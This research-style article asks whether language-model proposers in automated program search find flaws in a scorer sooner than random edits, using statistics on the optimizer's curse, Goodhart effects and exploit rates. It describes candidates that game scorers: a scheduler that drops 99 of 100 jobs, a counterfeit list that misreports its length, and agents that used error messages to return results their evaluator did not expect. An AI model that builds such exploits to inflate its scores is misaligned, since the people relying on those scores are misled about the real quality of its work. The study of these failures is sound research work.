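# Do language-model proposers find flaws in a scorer faster than blind search?

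## What is being compared, and what does "faster" mean?

Automated program search improves software without a person writing each new version. A proposer writes a candidate program, and a scorer runs it and returns a number. The search keeps the high-scoring candidates, gives some of them back to the proposer to use in its next attempt, and repeats this, often thousands of times. Since 2023 the proposer has often been a large language model, which can write working code from a description. The same loop can also improve plans or prompts (the written instructions given to a language model).

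A scorer only approximates what its author wanted. A candidate's true value is how well it does what the scorer's author wanted. An exploit is a candidate that scores highly because of a flaw in the scorer, without the true value to match. The dispute is over whether a proposer that understands the task finds such flaws in fewer tries than random variation does.

### The loop, on a small example

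One example is a program that must put 100 database jobs in order. Some jobs touch the same record and have to wait for each other, so the order determines the makespan, which is the time when the last job finishes. A benchmark called transaction scheduling uses almost exactly this task. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gives its scoring formula as 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), so a makespan of 366 scores about 2,725 and a makespan of 229 scores about 4,348.

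One round of the search goes as follows.

1. The proposer receives a description of the task, a starting program, or both.
2. It writes a new ordering program.
3. The scorer runs that program on a workload, checks that the output is a legal schedule, simulates the schedule and computes the score.
4. The search stores the program with its score and throws away programs that crash or fail the check.
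5. It picks a few of the better programs, shows them to the proposer, and starts again.

The two scores above come from a real run in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), where a search started from a standard scheduling method at 2,725 and ended at 4,348. The winning program builds two starting schedules in two different ways, keeps the better one, and refines it through many small rearrangements. It is recognizably a good scheduler, so this run is an example of honest progress on the task.

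Researchers have used language models to make the changes since at least 2022, when *Evolution through Large Models* compared how well model-written and random edits repaired small bugs. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues described an optimization problem in plain language, listed earlier solutions with their scores, and asked the model for better ones. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch, which evolved short Python functions and found new results in combinatorics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the method to whole code files. One rule it produced for scheduling jobs recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, so the toy example is close to things people deploy.

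### What each proposer knows

Random edits are at the bottom of the range. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes one such procedure, whose steps include inserting a new variable at a random place, computing it with an operation from a fixed list, and deleting each existing operation with probability 0.1. The search is blind because the procedure contains no representation of what the task or the scorer means. It still contains human knowledge, since the researchers chose the operations and tuned the procedure so that it could in principle reproduce FunSearch's best programs, but it stalled well short of them after more than 50 million programs. That result concerns real progress on a mathematical problem, so it doesn't show how random edits compare with language models at finding exploits.

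The next proposer is a language model that writes each new program from the task description alone, without feedback from the scores. Drawing N programs this way and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-N sampling. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, drew 8,000 such programs per task as a baseline for more elaborate searches.

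The same model can also see earlier candidates and their scores. FunSearch puts two past programs in the prompt, sorted by score, and asks the model to write the next version. This feedback contains information about both the task and the scorer. Suppose a program that loses some jobs scores 4,973, while the program with the best complete schedule scores 4,386 (both figures come from the runs in *Evolution or Illusion?*). A prompt containing both programs would contain a hint about the scorer's flaw, even if nobody had described the flaw in writing.

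Written criticism gives the proposer an explanation as well as the numbers. Whether it helps the proposer find exploits depends on what the critic writes. The comment "the score rises when fewer jobs appear" reveals the scorer's flaw, whereas "jobs 12 and 40 wait for the same record" helps with scheduling. Criticism can also discourage exploits. In one set-up in *SpecBench* (2026), the model reviews the history of its own search, and a warning about likely exploitation is added to later prompts.

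The proposer at the top can read the scorer's code. In the scheduling benchmark, it would see that the check tests only whether the output is a permutation of the job numbers in that output, and never counts the jobs. It could find the flaw without a single trial. Permission to read the code is different from permission to change it, which would let a proposer raise its score without finding a flaw. AlphaEvolve cannot alter its evaluation function, and the agents in *BAITBENCH* (2026) work against a fixed, read-only evaluator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) treats the risk as greatest when an agent can both inspect and modify the scoring code.

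Proposers do not always use the access they have. An audit in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) found that 120 of 131 failed evaluations had exposed the evaluator's file location in an error message, yet no candidate program searched that location. Two runs used error messages to send themselves extra results. One of them first tested whether a message would come back, then simulated about 150 rules on sequences it had generated and returned their rankings as errors. The messages contained no hidden test data, but a proposer that officially saw only code and scores had still learned something about how its scorer behaved.

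The methods in this range don't differ by one factor at a time, because every language model, including the one that sees only the task description, brings general knowledge of tests and scorers from its training. Replacing random edits with a language model therefore adds several things at once: fluency in code, understanding of the task, a sense of what normal solutions look like, and familiarity with how scorers fail. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) calls the model's edits "learned proposal operators" for roughly this reason. Comparing one model with and without past scores is a much cleaner test, but it answers a narrower question.

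### Three ways for a score to mislead

**Noise.** The scheduling scorer draws a random workload for each evaluation, so a mediocre program can score well by getting an easy one. When a search keeps the best of many noisy scores, the winning program is, on average, worse than its score suggests (the optimizer's curse). Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run for this reason. Noise offers no trick to discover, so a proposer's understanding can matter only indirectly, through how good its candidates are and how much they vary. A program that tampers with the random draw counts as an engineered exploit instead.

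**Degenerate solutions** skip most of the task. The benchmark's most extreme case schedules one job from each workload of 100 and drops the other 99. The makespan falls to 46, the score jumps to 21,277, and the check passes because a list of one job is a valid permutation of itself. The code can be very short, and a random edit that makes a loop stop early might produce it. A language model might write it immediately, or it might almost never write it because ordinary schedulers schedule every job.

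**Engineered exploits** need several coordinated steps aimed at how the scorer works. Suppose the scorer's author repairs the check by requiring a list of length 100. A program could then return its own kind of list, which reports a length of 100 but yields a single job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case, in which a mathematician using AlphaEvolve described a candidate that redefined the length of a list. The score doesn't rise until every step is in place, so random edits earn nothing for partial progress, whereas a language model can write the whole exploit in one reply.

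The last two are hard to separate. On a data-transfer task in the same benchmark family, the scorer takes prices from the candidate's output, so a program can deliver all the data and still misstate the cost. That program does all the work, but misstating the cost is much simpler than producing a counterfeit list.

So there may be no single answer to which method finds flaws faster. A language model could be slower than random edits at finding omissions, far faster at constructing counterfeit objects, and about as fast at finding scores inflated by noise. An experiment that pools all inflated scores would then produce an average that depends mostly on which flaws its scorer had.

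### Faster by which clock?

Speed here means how soon a search reaches its first exploit, the first candidate whose high score comes from a flaw in the scorer. We can measure this in at least three ways: by the number of candidates evaluated, by the money or tokens used to make the proposals, or by elapsed time. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and price a model's input and output. Elapsed time depends heavily on how much of the work can run in parallel.

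The invented figures below show how much these can differ. In this example, scoring takes one second, a model call takes one minute, and 100 processes can run in parallel. The model that sees past scores makes one proposal at a time, waiting for each result before making the next.

| Proposer | Candidates before first exploit | Tokens | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 1,000,000 | none | 2.8 hours |
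| Model with task description only | 4,000 | 20 million | 41 minutes |
| Model shown past candidates | 1,000 | 30 million | 17 hours |

Each column has a different winner. The token figures assume 5,000 tokens per fresh program and 30,000 per proposal with history, a ratio close to the roughly sixfold difference Oved and colleagues measured in their token study.

Published runs on problems without a flawed scorer show the same kind of disagreement between measures of speed. Yang and colleagues had several models search for two hidden numbers, with up to eight guesses per step. In one setting, text-bison averaged 4.0 steps and 33.4 distinct guesses, while GPT-4 averaged 6.0 steps and 26.0 distinct guesses. Which was faster depends on whether steps or guesses matter more. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve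 beat a known mathematical bound much sooner on 20 parallel threads than on two, but used more model calls in total. On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but was still the cheapest way to reach the result, at a few dollars.

A claim that language models find flaws "faster" means little without a stated measure of speed. The number of candidates evaluated before finding a flaw is the natural measure for studying the effect of a proposer's knowledge, because it isolates the quality of each guess. Cost or elapsed time is usually more useful to someone deciding how to run a search.

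Finding an exploit sooner doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and how quickly a search finds a flaw is a separate measurement from how quickly programs that use the flaw come to dominate the search. A capable proposer may also reach honest improvements sooner, and an exploit matters mainly if the search keeps it. The search in the scheduling example surely would, since 21,277 is more than four times the highest honest score on record. If a search shows its best programs to the proposer, the proposer will then start building new programs from the exploit, while independent sampling simply has one bad winner.

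### The two rival claims

Both sides can accept the point in Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that a search can exploit a scorer's defect without understanding it. If an exploit turns up among the candidates, keeping the high scorers is enough. The two sides disagree about whether a proposer's knowledge raises or lowers the exploit rate p, the probability that any one proposal is an exploit.

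One claim is that a language model's knowledge of code leads it directly to exploits. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, including test suites and their failures. From this they learn that validators can fail to count things and that programs can redefine functions other code relies on. They can also carry out a plan with several steps in a single proposal. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest this view when they write that AlphaEvolve's exploits can be "particularly ingenious" because a language model makes the edits. However, they were describing their experience with one system and did not compare it with a random-edit version. If the claim is right, language models should need fewer candidates than random edits to reach a first exploit, with the widest gap on engineered exploits. The exploit rate should rise as the proposer is shown more of the scorer, stronger models should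 find flaws sooner, and the same familiar tricks should appear across unrelated tasks.

The opposing claim rests on the plausibility prior, a proposer's tendency to produce candidates that resemble ordinary, good-faith solutions. A language model asked for a scheduler writes something like the schedulers people write, nearly all of which schedule every job. Random edits lack this tendency, so they produce unusual candidates early, and many scorer flaws involve such candidates. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) gives this view some support. In its experiment, language models edited small programs 300 times in a row with no scorer involved. The median chain visited about 10 distinct program structures, against about 143 for random edits. But a narrow search avoids flaws only if they lie outside the region it covers, and an experiment without a scorer can't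 test that. The number of structures also varied a lot, and one model with step-by-step reasoning switched on visited as many as 225.

If the prior protects the scorer, random edits should reach degenerate solutions in fewer candidates than a language model does, and a model working only from the task description should have a low exploit rate even when the scorer is badly broken. The protection should weaken when prompts ask for unusual solutions, or when odd, high-scoring solutions enter the history the model sees. The two claims therefore differ most when the model has seen no scores and the scorer has a simple omission. They are harder to tell apart on engineered exploits, because random edits will rarely assemble one under either claim, and the claims then differ only on how often a language model would produce one.

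## How much does the number of candidates inflate the score by itself?

Noise alone can inflate a search's best score, for example when a scheduler happens to be tested on an easy workload. This inflation grows with the number of candidates, so anyone comparing proposers has to subtract it before attributing the remaining inflation to exploits.

### The winner's expected overstatement

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the problem in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended project will tend to be worth less than its estimate.

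Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the highest-scoring candidate's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The proof compares this candidate, the winner, with the best candidate, the one with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overstatement, its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's. The best candidate's overstatement averages zero, because noise doesn't affect which candidate is best, so the winner's averages zero or more. This holds for noise of any shape, provided each candidate's score is right on average.

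We need a more specific model to find the size of the effect. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus independent noise. True values are normally distributed with variance s², and the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance e². Roughly, the proposer determines s and the scorer determines e.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
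2. Let κ(N) be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winner's score is then √(s² + e²) · κ(N) above the score of a typical candidate.
3. That lead is partly merit and partly luck. For normal variables the expected split follows the variances: a fraction s² / (s² + e²) of any candidate's lead is true value, and a fraction e² / (s² + e²) is noise.
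4. The search picked the winner by its score alone, so the same split applies to the winner. Its expected overstatement is

(e² / (s² + e²)) · √(s² + e²) · κ(N).

When s = e = 1, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. All figures below are relative to that average, in standard deviations of the noise.

| Candidates (N) | κ(N) | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
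|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 2.3 at 1,000 candidates to about 3.4 at a million. A blind search that makes up for poor proposals by trying many more of them therefore adds fairly little overstatement from noise.

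The overstatement also depends on how far apart the candidates' true values are. It is largest when they are equal, because noise alone then decides the winner. In an example that Ben-Haim reprints from Smith and Winkler, three candidates have the same true value, and the winner's score overstates it by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. The overstatement falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. A simulation error in the original paper had made the overstatement seem to shrink much faster, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

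### More candidates usually help, unless the errors have heavy tails

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, calls this regressional Goodhart when the cause is that the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Its example is picking basketball players by height alone. The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* treats as the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. In the table above, the correction is to halve the winner's lead.

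That remedy depends on s and e, which a search has to estimate. Also, if the noise level is the same for every candidate, shrinking all the scores by one factor leaves their order unchanged, so the search picks the same program and reports a less inflated score for it.

With normally distributed noise, though, searching more candidates still finds better programs. The winner of 1,000 candidates has a more inflated score than the winner of four, but its true quality is also about three times as far above average.

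In an early study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also modeled score as value plus noise. They used reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One large reward model stood in for true value, and smaller ones trained on its judgments served as scorers. They drew up to 60,000 answers and kept the one with the highest score. If normally distributed noise were the only problem, true value should have risen steadily with the score, but it rose at first and then fell. They concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions of the value-plus-noise model or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work.

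Heavy-tailed errors can produce such a fall. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, and a very large sum of such values is usually due to one enormous term. A candidate can get a very high score through exceptional true value or through one extreme error. If extreme errors are much more common than exceptional candidates, nearly all the top-ranked candidates are ordinary ones with extreme errors.

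Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assumed that errors in the score are independent of true value, and studied the candidates that score above a threshold as it rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the expected true value of these candidates falls back to that of a random candidate. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, their expected true value grows without bound.

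El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined whether score and true value still correlate among the top scorers. With normal errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. With exponential errors and a cap on true value, it reaches zero, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law errors that have a thicker tail than true value, it turns negative, and selecting harder makes the result worse. By their rough guide for thick-tailed errors, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and keeping the best of 1,000 candidates is roughly ten times more selective than keeping the top 1%.

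None of this shows which kind of tail a real scorer has. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also warned that real errors probably depend on true value, while their theorems for light tails assume they don't.

A buggy program scorer looks quite different from those reward models. Chance variation in workloads doesn't produce a scoring error as large as the one for the scheduler that drops 99 of its 100 jobs. One such program doesn't establish a distribution, but a scorer with a flaw like this behaves as if its errors had a heavy tail, with small errors for most candidates and very large ones for a few. Adding candidates then matters mainly because it raises the chance that one of them hits the flaw, which depends on the proposer's exploit rate and not on κ(N).

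### Noise in a loop that rewrites its own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the inflation in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. The main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents, and solving grade-school maths problems. In each of 20 generations, the model saw its current instruction, a description of the task and four mistakes, and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and adopted the top rewrite if it beat the current instruction. The held-out score came from another 600 questions that played no part in the choice.

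Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses before the runs began and ran each condition eight times. The final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. One question in a set of 16 is worth 6.25 points, so two or three lucky answers account for the whole gap.

With 16 times as many questions, the noise fell to a quarter, and the gap for the smaller model on question sorting fell from 17.3 points to 1.4, a factor of about 12. The formula roughly accounts for this drop, because the overstatement is proportional to the noise, e, when the noise is large compared with the spread of true values, and to e² when it is small. Quartering the noise can therefore shrink the overstatement by a factor of 4 to 16. The agreement is loose because the formula covers one choice, while these loops made up to 20 in a row.

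The loop sometimes produced a real improvement even when the gap was large. With 16 questions, the smaller model's accuracy at sorting questions improved by 13.7 points, on top of the inflation. On the banking messages, its selection score rose by 12.5 points, but its held-out accuracy showed no detectable change (−0.6 points).

**Most rewrites were harmful.** In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the 600 held-out questions, including those the loop rejected. The first rewrite of a bare one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

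This makes the curse worse, because a harmful rewrite gets adopted only when noise raises its score enough to beat the current instruction's. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise. The error in its score averages zero over all possible scores, but 1.53 standard deviations over the scores that would get it adopted. A loop can therefore adopt a series of changes, each with a measured gain, while its real performance declines.

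The loop compares all four rewrites with the same current instruction on the same questions. If the current instruction happens to do badly on those questions, all four rewrites look better than they are. This shared error can't change which rewrite ranks first, because it shifts all four scores equally, but it can push the whole batch past the threshold for adoption. Hu and Tang's version of the formula separates the shared error from the noise specific to each candidate. The candidate-specific noise accounted for 44 to 60% of the noise variance, and only that part enters the κ(N) term.

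Their model predicted the overstatement well on average for rewrites adopted in the first generation, before the loop had reused any questions. With 16 questions, it predicted 9.0 points and the observed overstatement was 9.1. With 64, it predicted 3.8 and the observed overstatement was 3.2. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On banking messages, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, though that figure comes from only four adoptions.

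Reusing the selection questions can make the loop reject a real improvement. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but scores 75% on the 16 selection questions. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will usually score below 75% on those questions and be rejected, unless it shares the current instruction's luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

Their data are consistent with lock-in but don't establish it. When the current instruction had itself won an earlier selection on the same 16 questions, newly adopted rewrites overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points. The model for fresh questions predicts 9.7, and a raised bar would produce this kind of reduction. Total inflation still grew, from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in the last ten. It is also unclear whether the raised bar did much harm, because about 14% of late rewrites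 had positive held-out effects, but these were small and within the measurement error.

Drawing new questions in every generation would remove the raised bar, but it gave a worse result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. The loop adopted twice as many rewrites and ended with a held-out gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when questions were reused. That comparison had only three runs per arm, and the loops with new questions also produced fewer valid rewrites. Still, the result is consistent with a proposer whose suggestions are mostly bad, since a loop that adopts fewer of them may do better.

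Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a prompt optimizer that uses a model's analysis of failures to revise programs and keeps a pool of candidates. A newer Qwen model did the task and a larger one proposed the changes. They compared two validation set sizes on question sorting, with the same scoring budget for each. With 16 validation questions, GEPA built a pool of 91 programs, and the reported gain was 45.0 points when the real gain was 18.5. With 256 questions, the budget allowed only 9 programs, and the reported gain was 17.0 points when the real gain was 19.0. The formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points for the small set, about half of the 26.5 observed, possibly because each program in the pool had already gone through some selection on the same questions.

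In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring only the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias of the reported gain. With 16 selection questions, this cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7 and took a tenth as much scoring as the loop normally does.

### What a better-informed proposer changes

A proposer's knowledge affects the result of the noise formula only through the average quality of its candidates, the spread of their true values, and how similar they are to one another.

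The candidates' average quality doesn't affect how much the winner's score overstates its true value, because making every candidate ten points better raises both by ten points. Average quality does matter once a loop adopts only apparent improvements, as the harmful rewrites showed. Spread and resemblance have larger effects on the overstatement, which the next table shows for 1,000 candidates and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table again gives true values relative to the proposer's average.

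| The 1,000 candidates | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent noise | 0 | 3.24 |
| True values with standard deviation 1, independent noise | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| True values with standard deviation 2, independent noise | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Standard deviation 1, correlation of 0.9 in both true value and noise | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The last row is almost identical to the result of a search with four independent candidates. Candidates this strongly correlated share most of what determines their scores, so the search can select only on the differences between them. A correlation of r in both true value and noise multiplies the winner's lead and its overstatement by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 candidates are equivalent to roughly 55 independent ones.

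Ben-Haim's reprint of Smith and Winkler includes a smaller case with two candidates of equal true value, where each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is usually too high. If the errors are identical, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's score is right on average.

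Similar candidates inflate the score very little if they succeed and fail on the same test cases, because the search then has little to select on. Inflation is worst when candidates are equally good overall but succeed on different cases. Some language-model proposals come close to that worst case. On the banking messages, the true accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter model's rewrites differed by only about 0.6 points, so a loop choosing among them on 16 questions would be choosing almost entirely by luck.

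The most direct evidence on a stronger proposer comes from runs in which Hu and Tang had a 14-billion-parameter model write the instructions for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On question sorting with 16 selection questions, the real gain roughly doubled, from 13.7 points when the small model wrote its own instructions to 26.1 when the larger model wrote them. Inflation went from 17.3 to 22.3 points, a difference well within the uncertainty of five and eight runs. On the other two tasks, inflation was nearly the same for both proposers. Gao and colleagues had found something similar with reward models, where proposers of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters ended up with almost the same gap between score and true value. Neither experiment included blind search, but among the language models they compared, a more capable proposer didn't noticeably increase this kind of inflation.

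There is less evidence on how many of a program search's candidates are independent. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduces EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 search runs of 100 iterations each, covering four search systems, five language models and 16 tasks. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added restored lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The paper's main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

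Much of that recycling is repeated adjustment of constants, so 100 programs from such a run probably amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts. The 30% shouldn't be converted into an effective number of candidates, though, because the number of lines two programs share doesn't determine whether they fail on the same test cases. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs again, ten times each, it typically produced a different program with about three quarters of the original score. EvoTrace also has no runs with random edits. Small random changes to one parent program would produce near-copies too, so it isn't clear which kind of search has more independent candidates per thousand.

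For the ten programming-contest tasks in EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs on the contest's private tests. In nine of 30 cases, the public score rose while the private result got worse, though in six of those the loss was at most 200 rating points. On one problem, the search system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610, even though both improved on the public tests. Across the whole set, the problem predicted such reversals better than the search system did. This suggests that the scorer was the main cause of the reversals, although every proposer was a language model.

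These reversals could come from lucky selection or from programs fitted to peculiarities of the public cases, and the rescoring doesn't show which. Private tests can expose a winner that was just lucky, because its luck doesn't carry over to new cases. They are much less effective at exposing a flaw in the scoring code itself. The scheduler that drops 99 jobs would score about as well on any new set of workloads if the same faulty check approved its output.

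## How does a proposer's prior set the wait for the first exploit?

A single exploit, such as the scheduler that drops 99 jobs, is enough to win a search. How soon the proposer finds one depends on the exploit rate p. The proposer's prior, the probability it gives each possible program before seeing any scores, sets p at the start.

### Independent draws

For a fixed scorer, p is the total probability that the proposer gives to programs that exploit it. If the draws are independent, the probability that none of N draws is an exploit is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one exploit is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. The average wait for the first exploit is 1/p draws.

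| Exploit rate p | Average wait | Chance of an exploit in 100 draws | In 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Individual searches vary a lot. With p = 0.001, half of them find an exploit within about 690 draws, while one in twenty needs about 3,000 or more, so one run per proposer is not enough for a reliable comparison. Finding nothing is also weak evidence, because 300 draws without an exploit are still compatible with an exploit rate of almost 1%.

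Averaging the exploit rate over tasks can also make the wait look too short. Suppose p is 0.1 on half the tasks and 0.0001 on the rest. The average wait is about 5,000 draws, nearly all of it from the tasks where exploits are rare, but a wait calculated from the average exploit rate of about 0.05 would be only 20 draws.

The same formula limits what a small search can reveal about a scorer. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared two cases in which score and true value are related in the same way except among the top-scoring fraction δ of candidates. The average true value of a best-of-N winner can differ between the two cases by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of true values. If a scorer goes wrong only on its top 0.1%, a best-of-20 search will look almost the same as a search with a sound scorer. They conclude that no finite pool of candidates can show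 that a larger search would be safe.

With independent draws, then, asking which proposer is faster amounts to asking which one gives the exploits more probability.

### Neither proposer is faster on every scorer

Every proposer's probabilities add up to one, so a language model that gives some programs more probability than random edits do must give others less. The model will find a flaw sooner than random edits will if the flaw affects only the programs it makes more likely, and later if the flaw affects only those it makes less likely.

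Wahi built a small model in which a proposer can produce only five outputs, a to e, and two scorers rate them.

| Output | Probability | True value | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A gives its top score to output e, a poor output that the proposer almost never produces. It also overrates output d, a milder exploit. Scorer B gives its top score to output a, which is worthless and very common.

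The output selected by best-of-N scores no higher than a given output only if all N draws score no higher than that output. Under scorer A, all outputs except e have a combined probability of 0.995, so best-of-N selects e with probability 1 − 0.995^N. The same calculation for each output gives the exact averages below.

| N | Scorer A: score | Scorer A: true value | Scorer B: score | Scorer B: true value |
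|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With scorer A, searching helps at first, and true value peaks at eight draws. By 100 draws, e wins 39% of the time and d wins most of the rest. By 1,000 draws, e wins 99% of the time. With scorer B, searching hurts from the start, and just two draws lower the average true value from 0.31 to 0.18.

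A uniform proposer, which produces each of the five outputs with probability 0.2 regardless of plausibility, needs five draws on average to find either scorer's top exploit. Wahi's proposer needs an average of 200 draws to find e, the top exploit for scorer A, and two to find a, the top exploit for scorer B. The uniform proposer is therefore 40 times faster with scorer A but takes two and a half times as long with scorer B, and this reversal comes entirely from changing the scorer.

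Gui and colleagues found a real case in which changing only the scorer determined whether accuracy fell. They used one language model to generate a fixed pool of 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When a reward model called Tulu scored each answer together with its question, they found no statistically supported decline in best-of-N accuracy as N grew. When Tulu scored the answers alone, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and then fell by 6 percentage points by best-of-256. The top-scoring 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average with the question included and 3.1 points less accurate without it. The missing information may not be the cause, because the decline was no longer significant when they masked the question but kept the usual format.

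### Distance from ordinary solutions is a poor guide

A proposer that strays farther from ordinary solutions doesn't necessarily find more exploits. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, all worthless, of which the scorer rewards only the second. The base proposer produces each with probability 1/3.

| Proposer | Probabilities | Distance from base | Average wait for the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
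| Base | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 3.0 draws |
| Far | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 6.7 draws |
| Near | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 2.5 draws |

Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The far proposer has moved about 20 times as far as the near one, but it has moved away from the exploit, so it takes more than twice as long to find the exploit.

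The distance a search moves from the base limits how much the scorer's average error can change. If the scorer's errors (its scores minus the true values) all lie within a range of width M, moving a distance d can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-N, d is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm. The limit is useful for very small searches, but from about 20 candidates onward it exceeds M, which is already the largest possible change, so it can't distinguish a safe search from a dangerous one.

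### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

The argument from probabilities adding up to one covers only independent draws. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result that also covers searches that react to the scores they see. They considered a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every function f that assigns scores to candidates. Let m be the number of different candidates a search has evaluated and y the sequence of scores it has seen. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

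Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible f. Averaged over all possible scorers, each method is equally likely to see any particular sequence of scores, so no method reaches high scores sooner than random search.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 programs is an exploit, and each is equally likely to be the one. Until a search finds the exploit, the scores carry no information about which untried program it is. Any search that never repeats a program therefore needs 500.5 evaluations on average, whatever proposer it uses.

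The theorem counts only different candidates, while the wait of 1/p counts every draw. A language model that writes the same scheduler 50 times has made 50 draws, but the theorem counts them as one evaluation. The theorem also doesn't cover computing time.

Some proposers may still be faster than others on the scorers people write. Wolpert and Macready state that the problems practitioners face certainly don't follow a uniform distribution. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, repeats that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving results and that the theorems aren't an argument for believing in it.

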